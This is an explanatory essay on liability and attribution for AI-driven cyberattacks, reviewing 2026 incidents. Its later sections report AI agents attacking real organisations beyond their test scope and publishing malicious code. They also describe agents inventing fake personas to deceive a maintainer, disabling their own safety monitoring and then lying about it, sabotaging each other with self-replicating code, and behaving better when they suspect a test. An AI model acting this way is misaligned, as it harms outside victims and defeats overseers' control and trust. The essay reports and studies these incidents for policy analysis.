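Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that if one replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports, they would read like an indictment with the defendant's confession. The comparison works because American companies are criminally responsible for many crimes that employees commit at work for the company's benefit. But the company's guilt derives from the employee's, and an AI agent that is legally a tool has no guilt to attribute to the company.

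It also fits some of the incidents less well. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models were told everything around them was simulated. A human tester who attacked a real company because of the same instructions would have a good defence.

Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish think a prosecution is possible. They argue that the CFAA's recklessness provision could apply to a company that turns off a model's safeguards, tells the model to exploit software flaws and leaves it some connection to the outside. They also cite Morris, whose worm kept causing damage without further direction from him.

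Even under the recklessness provision, prosecutors would have to prove that the break-in was intentional, because the provision begins with "intentionally accesses". Recklessness is enough only for the damage. Morris meant his worm to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI by all accounts meant its models to attack only targets inside the test. Cohen and colleagues also cite a case in which a judge let customers sue Porsche over a software update that damaged their cars, but Porsche had meant to send the update to those cars. The Morris ruling therefore supports OpenAI's defence more than the prosecution.

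Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who specialises in AI governance, told Johnson that only the first company to have such an accident could claim ignorance, and that by the third or fourth it is hard to argue that the company did not act knowingly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a laboratory runs 10,000 tests a year and each has a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing an escape. The laboratory should expect two escapes a year, and the chance of at least one is about 86%. It knows that an escape is likely but does not intend one, just as the builder of a skyscraper may expect an accident without intending it. The law usually treats this kind of knowledge as evidence of recklessness or negligence. Kajunju's argument is therefore strong for a civil claim but would probably not be enough for the CFAA.

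Former prosecutors disagree as well. Tucker (2026), in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, quotes Michael Zweiback, who thinks the Justice Department has laws it could use against a company that tests its agents recklessly. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, calls it "a pretty big stretch" to say the companies meant to do this. Leonard Bailey, who headed the department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not use the CFAA in its current form.

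The FBI had announced no investigation by late September 2026. Its director, Kash Patel, suggested to Congress that the bureau would concentrate on people who build models to commit crimes. In Australia, an inquiry into OpenAI's breach of a health department website will examine whether the company could face criminal charges, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026).

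Civil cases have moved faster. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and then subpoenaed OpenAI (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). He sued on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance, so the state does not have to prove that anyone at OpenAI meant to attack Hugging Face. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous, had removed their protections, and missed earlier signs that agents had got out. Bonta also accuses the company of obstructing his investigation (Johnson 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). The state still has to prove these allegations.

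A victim such as Hugging Face could make a similar argument in a negligence suit. Escape from a test is probably the easiest of the three cases for such a claim, because the developer chose the model, the safeguards and the containment, and no customer or criminal shares the blame. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record every decision to reduce safeguards, who approved it and why. These records would help protect a company that had considered the risk carefully, but would be very useful to the plaintiff if the company had not. The EU directive would help the victim less, because a model still in testing is probably not yet on the market.

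Other proposals would make it easier to sue. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that a bill from Representative Lori Trahan, the CLAIM Act, would help third parties sue AI developers. *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* (LaCasse) describes two of Ohm's ideas. People harmed by an agent's cyberattack could sue its developer or user under the CFAA, and liability for serious injuries or deaths would be strict, so victims would not have to prove carelessness.

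Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, offered Tucker a comparison with a tiger whose owner had left the cage unlocked. Under the traditional rule for tigers, the owner has to pay for injuries even if the cage was locked. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has argued for a similar rule for the most dangerous AI development, since developers know more about the risks than anyone else and would take more care if they had to pay for every accident.

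Laboratories run these tests to find out whether a model is dangerous before releasing it. The main objection to strict liability is that if developers had to pay for every escape, however careful they had been, some would test less or look less hard for escapes. Anthropic found its own incidents by reviewing old test records, and two of the three victims had not noticed anything. Strict liability would work better if the law also rewarded developers for looking for escapes and reporting them.

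## Attribution: naming who is responsible

Attribution means establishing, and often publicly declaring, who is responsible for an attack. Prosecutions and lawsuits need a defendant whom a court can reach, but the people who wrote WannaCry and NotPetya, the two big worms of 2017, apparently worked for governments that would never hand them over. Other governments therefore publicly accused those governments. Attribution of the two worms led to criminal charges, sanctions and a billion-dollar insurance dispute.

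### The machine, the person and the sponsor

Herbert Lin, in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, gives three possible answers to who is responsible: a machine, the person at its keyboard, and the party on whose behalf that person acted. In his invented example, an attack on a US military computer in San Francisco comes from a computer in Arkansas that belongs to Karen, aged 84. Malware on her computer leads to another in Greece, where George launched the attack. George is a Chinese citizen and a member of a Russian crime gang. The gang's boss is a close friend of a Russian intelligence officer, who recently complained to him over dinner about the San Francisco facility.

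Investigators trace the machine through server logs, network addresses and malware. They may need a search warrant or a foreign government's help for every computer along the way. Even a complete trace identifies only the computer, and the person using it may have stolen George's password. Identifying that person takes other evidence, such as a forum post, a payment record or a photograph. Identifying the sponsor often takes spies and intercepted calls as well. Lin considers naming the sponsor partly a political judgement, because no agreed rule settles whether Greece, China, the gang or Russia is responsible for what George did.

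Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, divide attribution into technical, operational and strategic levels and find that certainty usually falls as investigators move from how an attack worked to who wanted it and why. Using more kinds of evidence helps investigators identify who is responsible. After intruders copied files from American military and research networks in the late 1990s, for example, investigators even checked old satellite pictures to see whether suspected buildings had gained new communications equipment.

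Attackers' habits, such as their working hours and the code they reuse, provide many useful clues to who they are. Chinese military hackers whom the United States charged in 2014 had set their systems to go inactive at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends, Shanghai time. Duqu, a spying program, shared rare pieces of code with Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, so researchers concluded that the same people wrote both. Attackers can also plant false clues. The malware that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics contained traces pointing to North Korea, but researchers at Kaspersky showed that somebody had forged one of them, and American prosecutors later charged Russian officers over the attack.

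Publicly naming an attacker adds a political decision to the experts' finding, as Britain's statement on NotPetya shows. According to the Foreign Office, the National Cyber Security Centre assessed that the Russian military was "almost certainly" responsible. Ministers then considered this assessment together with "the broader context" and judged that the Kremlin was responsible, going beyond the centre's finding about the military. They also had to decide whether to publish at all, since an accusation can rally allies and justify sanctions but may also expose a source or spoil a negotiation.

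### WannaCry and NotPetya compared

| | WannaCry | NotPetya |
|---|---|---|
| Outbreak | 12 May 2017 | 27 June 2017 |
| US accusation | North Korea, 18 December 2017 | Russian military, 15 February 2018 |
| Delay | 220 days | 233 days |
| Other countries that joined at the time | UK, Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Japan | UK, Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Denmark |
| US criminal charges made public | One programmer, September 2018 | Six military officers, October 2020 |
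| Sanctions | US in September 2018, EU in July 2020 | US in March 2018, EU in July 2020 |

Suspicion of North Korea arose within days. On 15 May 2017 Neel Mehta, a researcher at Google, pointed out that an early version of WannaCry shared code with a program used by the Lazarus Group, hackers whom researchers had already linked to North Korea. Newspapers reported in June that the NSA agreed, and British officials publicly blamed North Korea in October, according to The Hill's *WH: Kim Jong Un behind massive WannaCry malware attack*. The American announcement came two months later.

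Tom Bossert, President Trump's homeland security adviser, defended the delay at a White House briefing, arguing that the harm from a mistake would have outweighed the benefit of a faster answer. He said the hard part was working out "who is operating the keyboard and on whose behalf", which are Lin's second and third questions. The evidence included links to earlier North Korean tools, methods and infrastructure, but Bossert said he could not share some of it.

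Prosecutors released much more detail the following September, when they unsealed a 179-page complaint against Park Jin Hyok, a programmer for a North Korean front company. The U.S. Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks* describes how investigators connected email and social media accounts, aliases, shared code and North Korean network addresses across several attacks, including the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures and the theft of $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank. The hackers had also spread versions of WannaCry through infrastructure they used elsewhere. The case against Park's group therefore does not rest on WannaCry's code alone, which anybody could have copied.

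When governments blamed Russia for NotPetya in February 2018, they published almost no evidence. The U.S. indictment of October 2020 named six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, and described what each allegedly did. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* (2020) lists four of them as developers of parts of NotPetya. Russia has denied responsibility from the start.

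Neither accusation hurt the accused government much. Bossert admitted that the United States had little pressure left to apply to North Korea. The White House promised Russia "international consequences", but an official would not say what they would be when asked (Government Executive, *White House Threatens 'Consequences' for 2017 Russian Cyberattack*, 2018). A month later the U.S. Treasury Department announced sanctions that cited both NotPetya and interference in the 2016 election, so nobody can tell how much of the penalty was for the worm. No court has tried Park or the six officers.

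The European Union took three years to impose sanctions for either worm. In July 2020 it imposed travel bans and asset freezes on six people and three organisations, including Park's employer and the GRU's Main Centre for Special Technologies, for the two worms and two other hacking operations. *EU imposes the first ever sanctions against cyber-attacks* (2020), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), states that such measures "should be distinguished from attribution of responsibility to a third state". The EU had punished a unit of the Russian military without formally declaring Russia responsible, which was presumably easier for 27 governments to agree on.

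It is unclear whether naming Russia changed its behaviour. The indictment alleges that the same GRU unit was still attacking targets in Georgia in 2019, well after the accusation and the first American sanctions. Russia may have become more careful about releasing worms that spread worldwide, but nobody can observe the worms it chose not to release.

Exposure has a clearer effect on spying. Rid and Buchanan describe an espionage operation that shut down within an hour of Kaspersky's report on it. A Chinese group that the security company Mandiant exposed in 2013 stopped for 41 days and stayed below its usual level of activity for almost 160. Spies can respond to exposure by withdrawing and starting again with new tools, but a government that has released a worm usually cannot call it back.

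### Accusations without evidence

Governments often ask the public to believe an accusation without seeing the evidence. The Internet Governance Project's *Understanding transnational attribution* notes that secret intelligence leaves persistent questions about how a state reached its finding. ORF America, a Washington think tank, calls missing evidence and low confidence valid grounds for criticism.

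The objection still holds when many countries make the same accusation, because they may be relying on the same intelligence. Six governments blamed Russia for NotPetya in February 2018, but they may not each have investigated it. The Australian Government (2018) cited advice from its own agencies and consultation with the United States and Britain. SecurityWeek reported that New Zealand's statement suggested it had relied on its partners' findings. For WannaCry, Bossert said that the other five accusing countries had "seen our analysis". Their agreement is some evidence, because intelligence agencies can spot weak reasoning, but they could all have been wrong if the shared intelligence was wrong.

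Rid and Buchanan think officials keep too much evidence secret, because publishing details makes an accusation more credible, lets outsiders correct and extend it, and helps other potential victims defend themselves. They accept the usual argument for secrecy, which is that publishing an intercepted message reveals to the other side which line is tapped. The response to the Sony attack supports their view. Many experts doubted the first American statement blaming North Korea and, according to Edwards (2017), remained sceptical until further evidence emerged.

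The criminal complaint against Park also suggests that governments can publish more than they do. Prosecutors made a detailed case less than nine months after Bossert's briefing, apparently without ruining American intelligence on North Korea. The FBI may have gathered some of that evidence after the briefing, so Bossert may not have been able to present as strong a case in December. In 2017 researchers at the RAND Corporation proposed an international body, independent of governments, that would examine evidence and publish findings. Neutral countries would find such a body more credible, but it would struggle to identify an attack's sponsor, because the best evidence of sponsorship often comes from the spies it would exclude.

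### Who paid for NotPetya

NotPetya did most of its harm in Ukraine. *Responding to “the Most Destructive and Costly Cyberattack in History”* (2018), from the Estonian research centre ICDS, reports that NotPetya disabled 10% of the country's computers and cost Ukraine 0.5% of its GDP. The Danish shipping company Maersk lost about $300 million. A Pennsylvania health system with two hospitals lost the use of its main clinical computers, including those for surgery and radiology, for about a week.

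Estimates of NotPetya's total damage are rough. Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) cites the security company ESET's claim that 80% of the damage was in Ukraine. But if Ukraine lost half a percent of its GDP, or about $560 million, the worldwide total would be around $700 million, far below the usual estimate of $10 billion. ESET's figure makes more sense as a share of infected machines than as a share of financial losses.

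Merck, the American drug company, claimed losses of about $1.4 billion after NotPetya infected more than 40,000 of its machines. Its property insurance covered "all risks", including damage to software, but its insurers refused to pay because the policies excluded damage from "hostile or warlike action" by a government or its agents, in peace or war. Governments had blamed the Russian military for the worm in order to shame it, but insurers could use that accusation to deny victims' claims.

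Merck won in a New Jersey trial court, and an appeals court upheld the decision on 1 May 2023. The insurers argued that "hostile" meant unfriendly and that any attack by the Russian military qualified. The judges read the word alongside the rest of the clause and earlier cases about war exclusions, and concluded that the exclusion required military action. An attack through commercial accounting software did not count, whether a government or a private criminal was behind it, so the court did not have to decide who wrote NotPetya. The insurers settled with Merck for an undisclosed sum in January 2024, shortly before the state's supreme court was due to hear the case.

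Mondelez, the maker of Oreo biscuits, had a similar dispute with its insurer, Zurich, over a loss of more than $100 million. Zurich relied on the same kind of exclusion in June 2018, less than four months after the governments' statements. The two companies settled in October 2022, during the trial.

By then insurers were rewriting their policies. In August 2022 the Lloyd's of London insurance market told its members that dedicated cyber policies must, from the end of March 2023, exclude at least state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's security or ability to function. The policies also had to explain how the parties would decide which state was behind an attack. Under model clauses that the market's trade association had published in November 2021, the main factor was whether the government of the country where the affected computers were located had blamed another state. Until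 it did, the insurer could rely on a reasonable inference about who was responsible, and did not have to pay while the question was unresolved. If the government took too long or never decided, the insurer had to prove a state's responsibility with other evidence. The association later offered versions without the clause on attribution.

An American victim of a second NotPetya might thus have to wait almost eight months for its own government to decide who was responsible, and a small company could go bankrupt in that time. Coverage would also depend on the policy's wording. One of the model clauses still covers computers located outside the country crippled by the attack. If that country were Ukraine, the insurer would probably pay for a drug company's machines in New Jersey but not for those in its Kyiv office.

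### When a model writes the code

An AI-driven worm might not leave some of the kinds of evidence that exposed Park and the GRU. Mehta found the link to North Korea in reused code. If a language model writes new attack code for each machine, the code's style will reflect the model, which thousands of unrelated people also use. The worm's activity would not follow its operator's working hours, and its code comments could be in fluent English whatever language the operator spoke.

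An example with invented numbers shows how much weaker a clue can become when a popular AI model produces it. Investigators think there is a 10% chance that a certain group wrote a worm (odds of 1 to 9). They then find a programming quirk that appears in 80% of that group's malware and 2% of everybody else's. The quirk is 40 times as likely if the group wrote the worm, which raises the odds to 40 to 9, or about 82%. Now suppose that the quirk comes from a popular model and appears in 60% of everybody else's malware too. It is then only 1.33 times as likely if the group wrote the worm, and the probability rises from 10% to just 13%. An investigator who didn't know that the quirk had become so common would still estimate 82%.

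The model's country of origin could mislead people in the same way. Finding a Chinese open-weight model in a worm would be weak evidence about the operator, because criminals anywhere can download one.

Bossert said that WannaCry's creators had combined parts from several sources, and that the way they joined them had "revealed their hand". With an AI-driven worm, the model might join the parts instead. According to the CyberWire, Rid advised investigators to remember that they face "a human adversary who adapts to you". Whoever launches an AI-driven worm is still such an adversary, but may make only a few decisions and so leave fewer mistakes to find.

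Other evidence would survive, because the operator has to release the first copy from somewhere, and may test the worm beforehand and pay to rent servers. A captured copy may also contain a written description of what its operator wants, which older worms such as Slammer lacked. An operator-launched AI worm needs instructions in ordinary language, and these could show whether the aim was theft, spying or destruction, unless the operator wrote them to mislead.

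If the worm uses a commercial model, the developer's logs may be the best evidence of who is responsible. Anthropic's account of the espionage campaign it disclosed in November 2025 shows the value and limits of such evidence. The company could follow the operation from inside, and saw the attackers pretend to be a security firm testing its clients' defences. It counted about thirty targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and the attackers got into a small number of them. Anthropic attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group it labelled GTG-1002.

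Anthropic did not publish the reasons for that confidence. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont criticised the complete lack of technical indicators, such as network addresses and file signatures, which other companies could have used to check the claim or search their own systems. Mandiant had published more than 3,000 of them when it accused a Chinese military unit in 2013. Anthropic reported that the attackers relied mostly on publicly available hacking tools, which provide little evidence of who is using them. Some critics also thought that the report served to advertise Claude's capabilities, although a company gains little from admitting that spies used its product.

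Anthropic's evidence seems strong on what the account did, because much of the activity ran on its own servers. Its claim about the sponsor may well be right, but outsiders have to take it on trust, as they did with NotPetya. A private company has now used records that only it holds to make the kind of accusation that governments spend months on. Developers could let a few outside investigators examine such records under a duty of confidentiality, which would protect customers' conversations and still give the public a second opinion.

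### Did any person intend the attack?

AI agents add a fourth question, which is whether any person intended the attack. It did not arise with WannaCry or NotPetya, and even Morris, who misjudged his worm's speed, meant it to enter other people's machines. Lin tells investigators to begin by separating accidents from foul play, but the accidents Lin describes are things like a programming error or a driver pressing the wrong pedal. Lin adds that some behaviour looks so deliberate that investigators presume malice. A program that guesses passwords, moves from machine to machine and copies files would once have met that standard easily, but it no longer does, because agents have broken into real organisations when nobody had told them to.

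A government could wrongly blame another government for an attack even if each step in its reasoning was reasonable. Suppose a small engineering company asks an AI agent to collect data on bridge loads, and the agent breaks into another country's transport ministry to get them. It copies itself to a few of the ministry's servers so that the job can continue if one goes down. The ministry correctly traces the traffic to a machine in a rival country. The account belongs to an employee who was asleep at the time, but that looks like a cover story. The company also has a contract with its country's navy, and the two governments are in a border dispute.

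These facts all fit a state attack on infrastructure. The skill of the break-in would also mislead investigators. Rid and Buchanan explain that Stuxnet was so complex, and so hard to test, that only a few governments could have built it. But investigators can infer an attack's sponsor from its skill only while such skill is rare, and a small company can now rent an agent that hacks very well.

People have made a similar mistake without AI. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, intruders got into several American military networks. Some of the traffic came through the Persian Gulf, and officials suspected Iraq. The intruders were two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who had coached them. Investigators found them within weeks, before anyone had acted on the suspicion. Rid and Buchanan warn that time pressure and prejudice lower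 the quality of attribution, and a worm spreading through hospitals would create a lot of time pressure. *Honing Cyber Attribution* warns that wrongly blaming states can feed hostility between governments, which makes the next false accusation easier to believe.

The engineering company could clear up the matter by handing over the agent's instructions and logs, if anyone asked for them in time. The ministry would look for an order to break in and for signs that anyone had used the stolen files for anything besides bridges. The request could go through the incident channel between the United States and China. But an innocent government might refuse because the logs also contained naval secrets, and refusing would make it look guilty.

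A government could also order an attack and then blame an AI agent for it. Edwards notes that attackers can disguise attacks as accidents or incompetence, and an AI agent makes the disguise more believable. Lin considers a similar excuse, in which a warship from the invented country of Elbonia fires on an American ship and Elbonia insists that the captain acted alone. Lin puts the burden of proof on Elbonia, which could punish the captain, let Americans question the crew, pay compensation, or show the orders it had sent. A government that blames an agent could similarly hand over the logs, let outsiders test the model with the same instructions, shut the agent down, and pay for the damage.

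Repeating the test would give evidence but not proof. If the model broke into the ministry in 30 of 100 runs with the harmless instructions, an accident would be believable. If it never did so in 1,000 runs, that excuse would look very weak, though the original situation might have differed in some way that mattered. The logs also need protection because a government that controls them can rewrite them. An operator could regularly deposit a digital fingerprint of its logs with somebody outside the country, so that later changes could be detected. Logs held by a foreign developer are harder to forge, but an attacker who expected an investigation could write innocent-looking instructions from the start.

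International law limits how far an army can excuse an attack by blaming its AI agent. Under the widely accepted articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, a state is responsible for what its armed forces do in their official role, even if they exceed their orders. It would be odd if a state could escape that responsibility by using software in place of an officer. A state is generally responsible for a private company's agent only if the state instructed, directed or controlled the conduct, although it may also have a duty to stop an attack it knows about.

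The hardest cases would involve an order so vague that the person who gave it could deny ordering an attack. Lin observes that leaders of loosely run organisations often state a general aim and leave the rest to subordinates, who may go further than the leader wanted. An intelligence chief could tell an AI agent to find out what a foreign ministry is planning without mentioning breaking in. The log would contain no order to attack, even though the chief knew what such an agent tends to do. Investigators would then have to consider what the chief expected as well as what the chief typed, and the model's behaviour in earlier tests would become part of the evidence.

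A mistaken accusation could also cost victims money. The insurers' model exclusions apply only to operations carried out by or on behalf of a state. They would not cover damage from the engineering company's agent, so its other victims could claim on their cyber policies unless another exclusion applied. But if their government had hastily blamed the rival country, their insurers could cite its statement and refuse to pay.

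Governments can lower these risks by answering the questions separately. On the first day, a ministry can name the servers and country an attack is coming from, which is all defenders need to block it, and add that it does not yet know whether anyone ordered the attack. Britain's statement on NotPetya separated the experts' assessment of the Russian military from the ministers' judgement of the Kremlin. A similar statement about an AI-driven worm would also need to give the evidence that a person intended the attack.

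## When nobody told the AI to attack

Since January 2026, AI agents have broken into several real organisations that nobody had told them to attack. Many of these agents were taking security tests, and as far as anyone can tell they were trying to finish the tasks people had given them. None of the agents was a self-sustaining AI worm, but these cases are still the best available evidence on how AI agents might spread without being told to, because they show what agents do when their instructions leave the method open.

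### Three agents and one server

In one experiment, agents wrote self-copying code that nobody had asked for. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes how researchers started three copies of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine. They told one copy to rewrite a Python program in Rust, another in Go and the third in TypeScript. The program ran on a fourth machine that all three could change, and none of the agents knew at first that the others existed. The researchers watched each episode for four hours and ran 120 episodes with each model.

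The agents could not carry out all three orders. Whichever model the researchers used, the agents soon treated the interference as deliberate and began to sabotage one another. They stopped one another's programs, locked one another out of the server, and disguised their code as another agent's. Anthropic describes some of what the agents released as "self-replicating malware".

The models differed mainly in how the fights ended. With Mythos 5, the agents reached a truce in 98% of episodes (about 118 of 120). With two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes either ended with one agent locking out the rest or did not end. In some other episodes, all but one agent gave up.

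The 98% figure counts only final outcomes, so it makes Mythos 5 look less aggressive than it was. In some episodes, one agent locked the others out by force before restoring their access. On a company's live server, customers might have noticed the lockout before the agents reached a truce. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* also reports that a model's general ability did not closely predict how well it settled conflicts.

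Several groups of Mythos 5 agents settled the matter by testing which version of the program performed best. In one group, the Rust agent looked for measures that seemed neutral but would favour Rust, and the agents that lost the test gave way. This was peaceful, but two of the three agents had dropped their instructions because of a deal no person had approved.

Anthropic reports how the conflicts ended but not how many episodes involved self-replicating code, so readers can't calculate how often it appeared. The agents also controlled the server from the start, so their code didn't have to break in anywhere, and the experiment is no evidence that it could have spread across the Internet. It is better evidence about motive than the Fudan tests, in which researchers told the models to survive. Here the orders concerned only a programming job, and self-copying code was a way to stop others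 from undoing it. The set-up is plausible, since two departments of a company could easily give their agents contradictory orders. Anthropic writes that behaviour it had seen in real use inspired the test.

### Exercises that reached real companies

After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own test records for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents among 141,006 runs. All three happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises.

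| Model | What led it outside | What it did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, in four runs | The fictional target shared its name with a real company's website | Took login details and got into a database holding several hundred rows of real data | The model recognised that the company was real and carried on |
| Mythos 5 | A document in the exercise mentioned a code package that did not exist | Published a malicious package under that name, which ran on 15 real systems, and used a security company's leaked credentials | The session ran out while the model was preparing another package |
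| An internal research model | Its assigned target had shut down | Scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into a company's application | The model recognised a real company and stopped |

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. That rate depends heavily on how many of the runs offered a working route to the Internet and a reason to take it, so it isn't the chance that Claude will attack a stranger.

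In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The models had been wrong about where they were, and the newest of the three had stopped by itself. Six weeks later, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic largely withdrew this verdict because of a closer study of how the models had reasoned. By then it had also found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6, and had searched about 481 million transcripts without finding any other case as serious.

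In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 kept calling the Internet a simulation. To find out whether this was an honest mistake, Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the run by itself. The copies judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems, but in the original run the model had clearly treated only about 1% of them that way. The researchers also went back to many points in the run and asked the model whether its actions might affect anything real. Soon after it decided to publish the package, it acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of its answers. By the time it published the package, it acknowledged this in almost none, although evidence that the Internet was real had been accumulating. Anthropic identifies two faults in the model's behavior, this biased reasoning and recklessness.

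The internal model's good behaviour was partly luck. When the researchers reran the end of its attack from the moment it saw the real company's name, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have had a 43% chance of stopping within a hundred. If the chances were not independent, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which case is closer to the truth. In July, Anthropic had taken a single run as a hopeful sign about its newest model, but one run was not enough evidence for that conclusion.

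Another test measured the effect of a plain reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, 55% of the time after one more step of its own work, and 40% after three. Even a clear instruction that the model obeys at first may therefore lose its effect within minutes.

These reruns are imperfect because the researchers had to simulate the Internet's responses. A rerun that starts in the middle of an attack also shows the model its own earlier misconduct, which may encourage more. Anthropic was investigating its own product, although its findings became less favourable as the investigation went on. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to review the incidents.

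### The fake accounts on GitHub

A worse case occurred at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in the last week of July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. This time AISI deliberately allowed Internet access, to measure what the models could do with the resources of a human attacker, and it did not tell them to leave outsiders alone. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

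In the most serious run, Mythos 5 attacked an open-source project. It submitted malicious code, invented several people, and used their accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped everything within about an hour. AISI found no resulting harm, but admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself judged the behavior to be severe overreach and dishonesty.

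One agent in these runs came closer to spreading when it left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, with directions to accounts and files it had set up. Agents in later runs found and used them. No program copied itself, but part of the attack remained in use after the run that started it had ended.

In some runs, a mistake in AISI's instructions made the exercise harder than intended and led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the rules. The mistake can't fully explain the attacks on outsiders, because agents also attacked them in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI has since searched about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

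In August AISI could not tell whether the agent thought its victims were real people. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tried to find out in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. When an agent works for a long time, its software replaces the older part of its record with a summary. The AISI team took the summary from just before the attack on the project, added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and let the model continue in a simulation. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds, but with all 16 it still attacked every time.

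The team then added a section telling the model not to attack. Mythos 5 attacked anyway in 3 of 25 tries. With so few tries, the true rate could be from about 4% to 30%, but a defender would want a rate much closer to zero.

Some of the model's arguments for carrying on were poor. For example, because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, Mythos 5 concluded that the maintainer must be an AI agent planted for the exercise. Human programmers who use such assistants keep the same kind of file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, and every one they observed favoured continuing. Weaker models from the same company made fewer invalid arguments, so a lack of ability does not explain them. The team suspects that a pull towards finishing the task does, but it had no access to the training records that might confirm this.

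To see how common the behaviour is, the team also wrote 100 simulated hacking exercises, each of which began with a record of failed attempts:

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason in its reasoning when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
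| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last column matters as much as the percentages. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, mostly because it ran into obstacles that a more capable model might get past. The drop from Mythos 5 to later Claude models may reflect real progress, but the later models also noted much more often that they might be taking an alignment test, which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of runs. A model that behaves well when it suspects a test may behave differently when it doesn't. GPT-6 Astra's 32% may instead overstate what it would do on the real Internet, because in 89% of runs it stated, correctly, that the results it was getting were fabricated.

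### OpenAI's cases

OpenAI had isolated the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, which was a stronger barrier than in any of Anthropic's incidents, but its models got out through a previously unknown flaw. The software developer Simon Willison explains that they were looking for the solutions to the hacking test they were taking (Willison 2026), so they attacked a real company in order to cheat.

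*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (Fortune, October 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October 2026, most of them from May or June. (These are separate from AISI's 19 actions.) In one case, an agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reports that this happened in June and that the Australian government did not hear of it until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

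In two other cases, agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's own safety monitoring, and one of them then falsely denied it. These cases did not involve attacks on outsiders, but they are harder to blame on an unusual test. OpenAI said harmless over-persistence was a possible cause but had no explanation it found satisfactory, according to *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, October 2026).

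Each of these cases lacked something a worm needs. The code in the three-agent experiment copied itself but stayed in a laboratory. The agents that reached real systems did not install working copies of themselves there, and Anthropic states that none of its models tried to copy itself out. The closest any case came to a worm's damage was the malicious package, which other people's software downloaded onto 15 machines. The package registry removed it within about an hour. Agents have broken into systems, deceived people, and written self-copying code without being told to, but so far no single incident has included all three.

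### What worm responses take for granted

The responses in this history were developed for programs that people wrote. The people who designed the responses could usually assume that a worm's code fixed its behaviour, that a human author had a purpose, that cleaning the machines ended the outbreak, and that the source was an enemy. The argument that these responses overlook AI alignment is that all four assumptions can fail when an AI agent spreads without being told to. The Morris worm is a useful test of this argument because it also did things its author had not wanted. If an assumption already failed in 1988 and the responses still worked, its failure now may not matter much.

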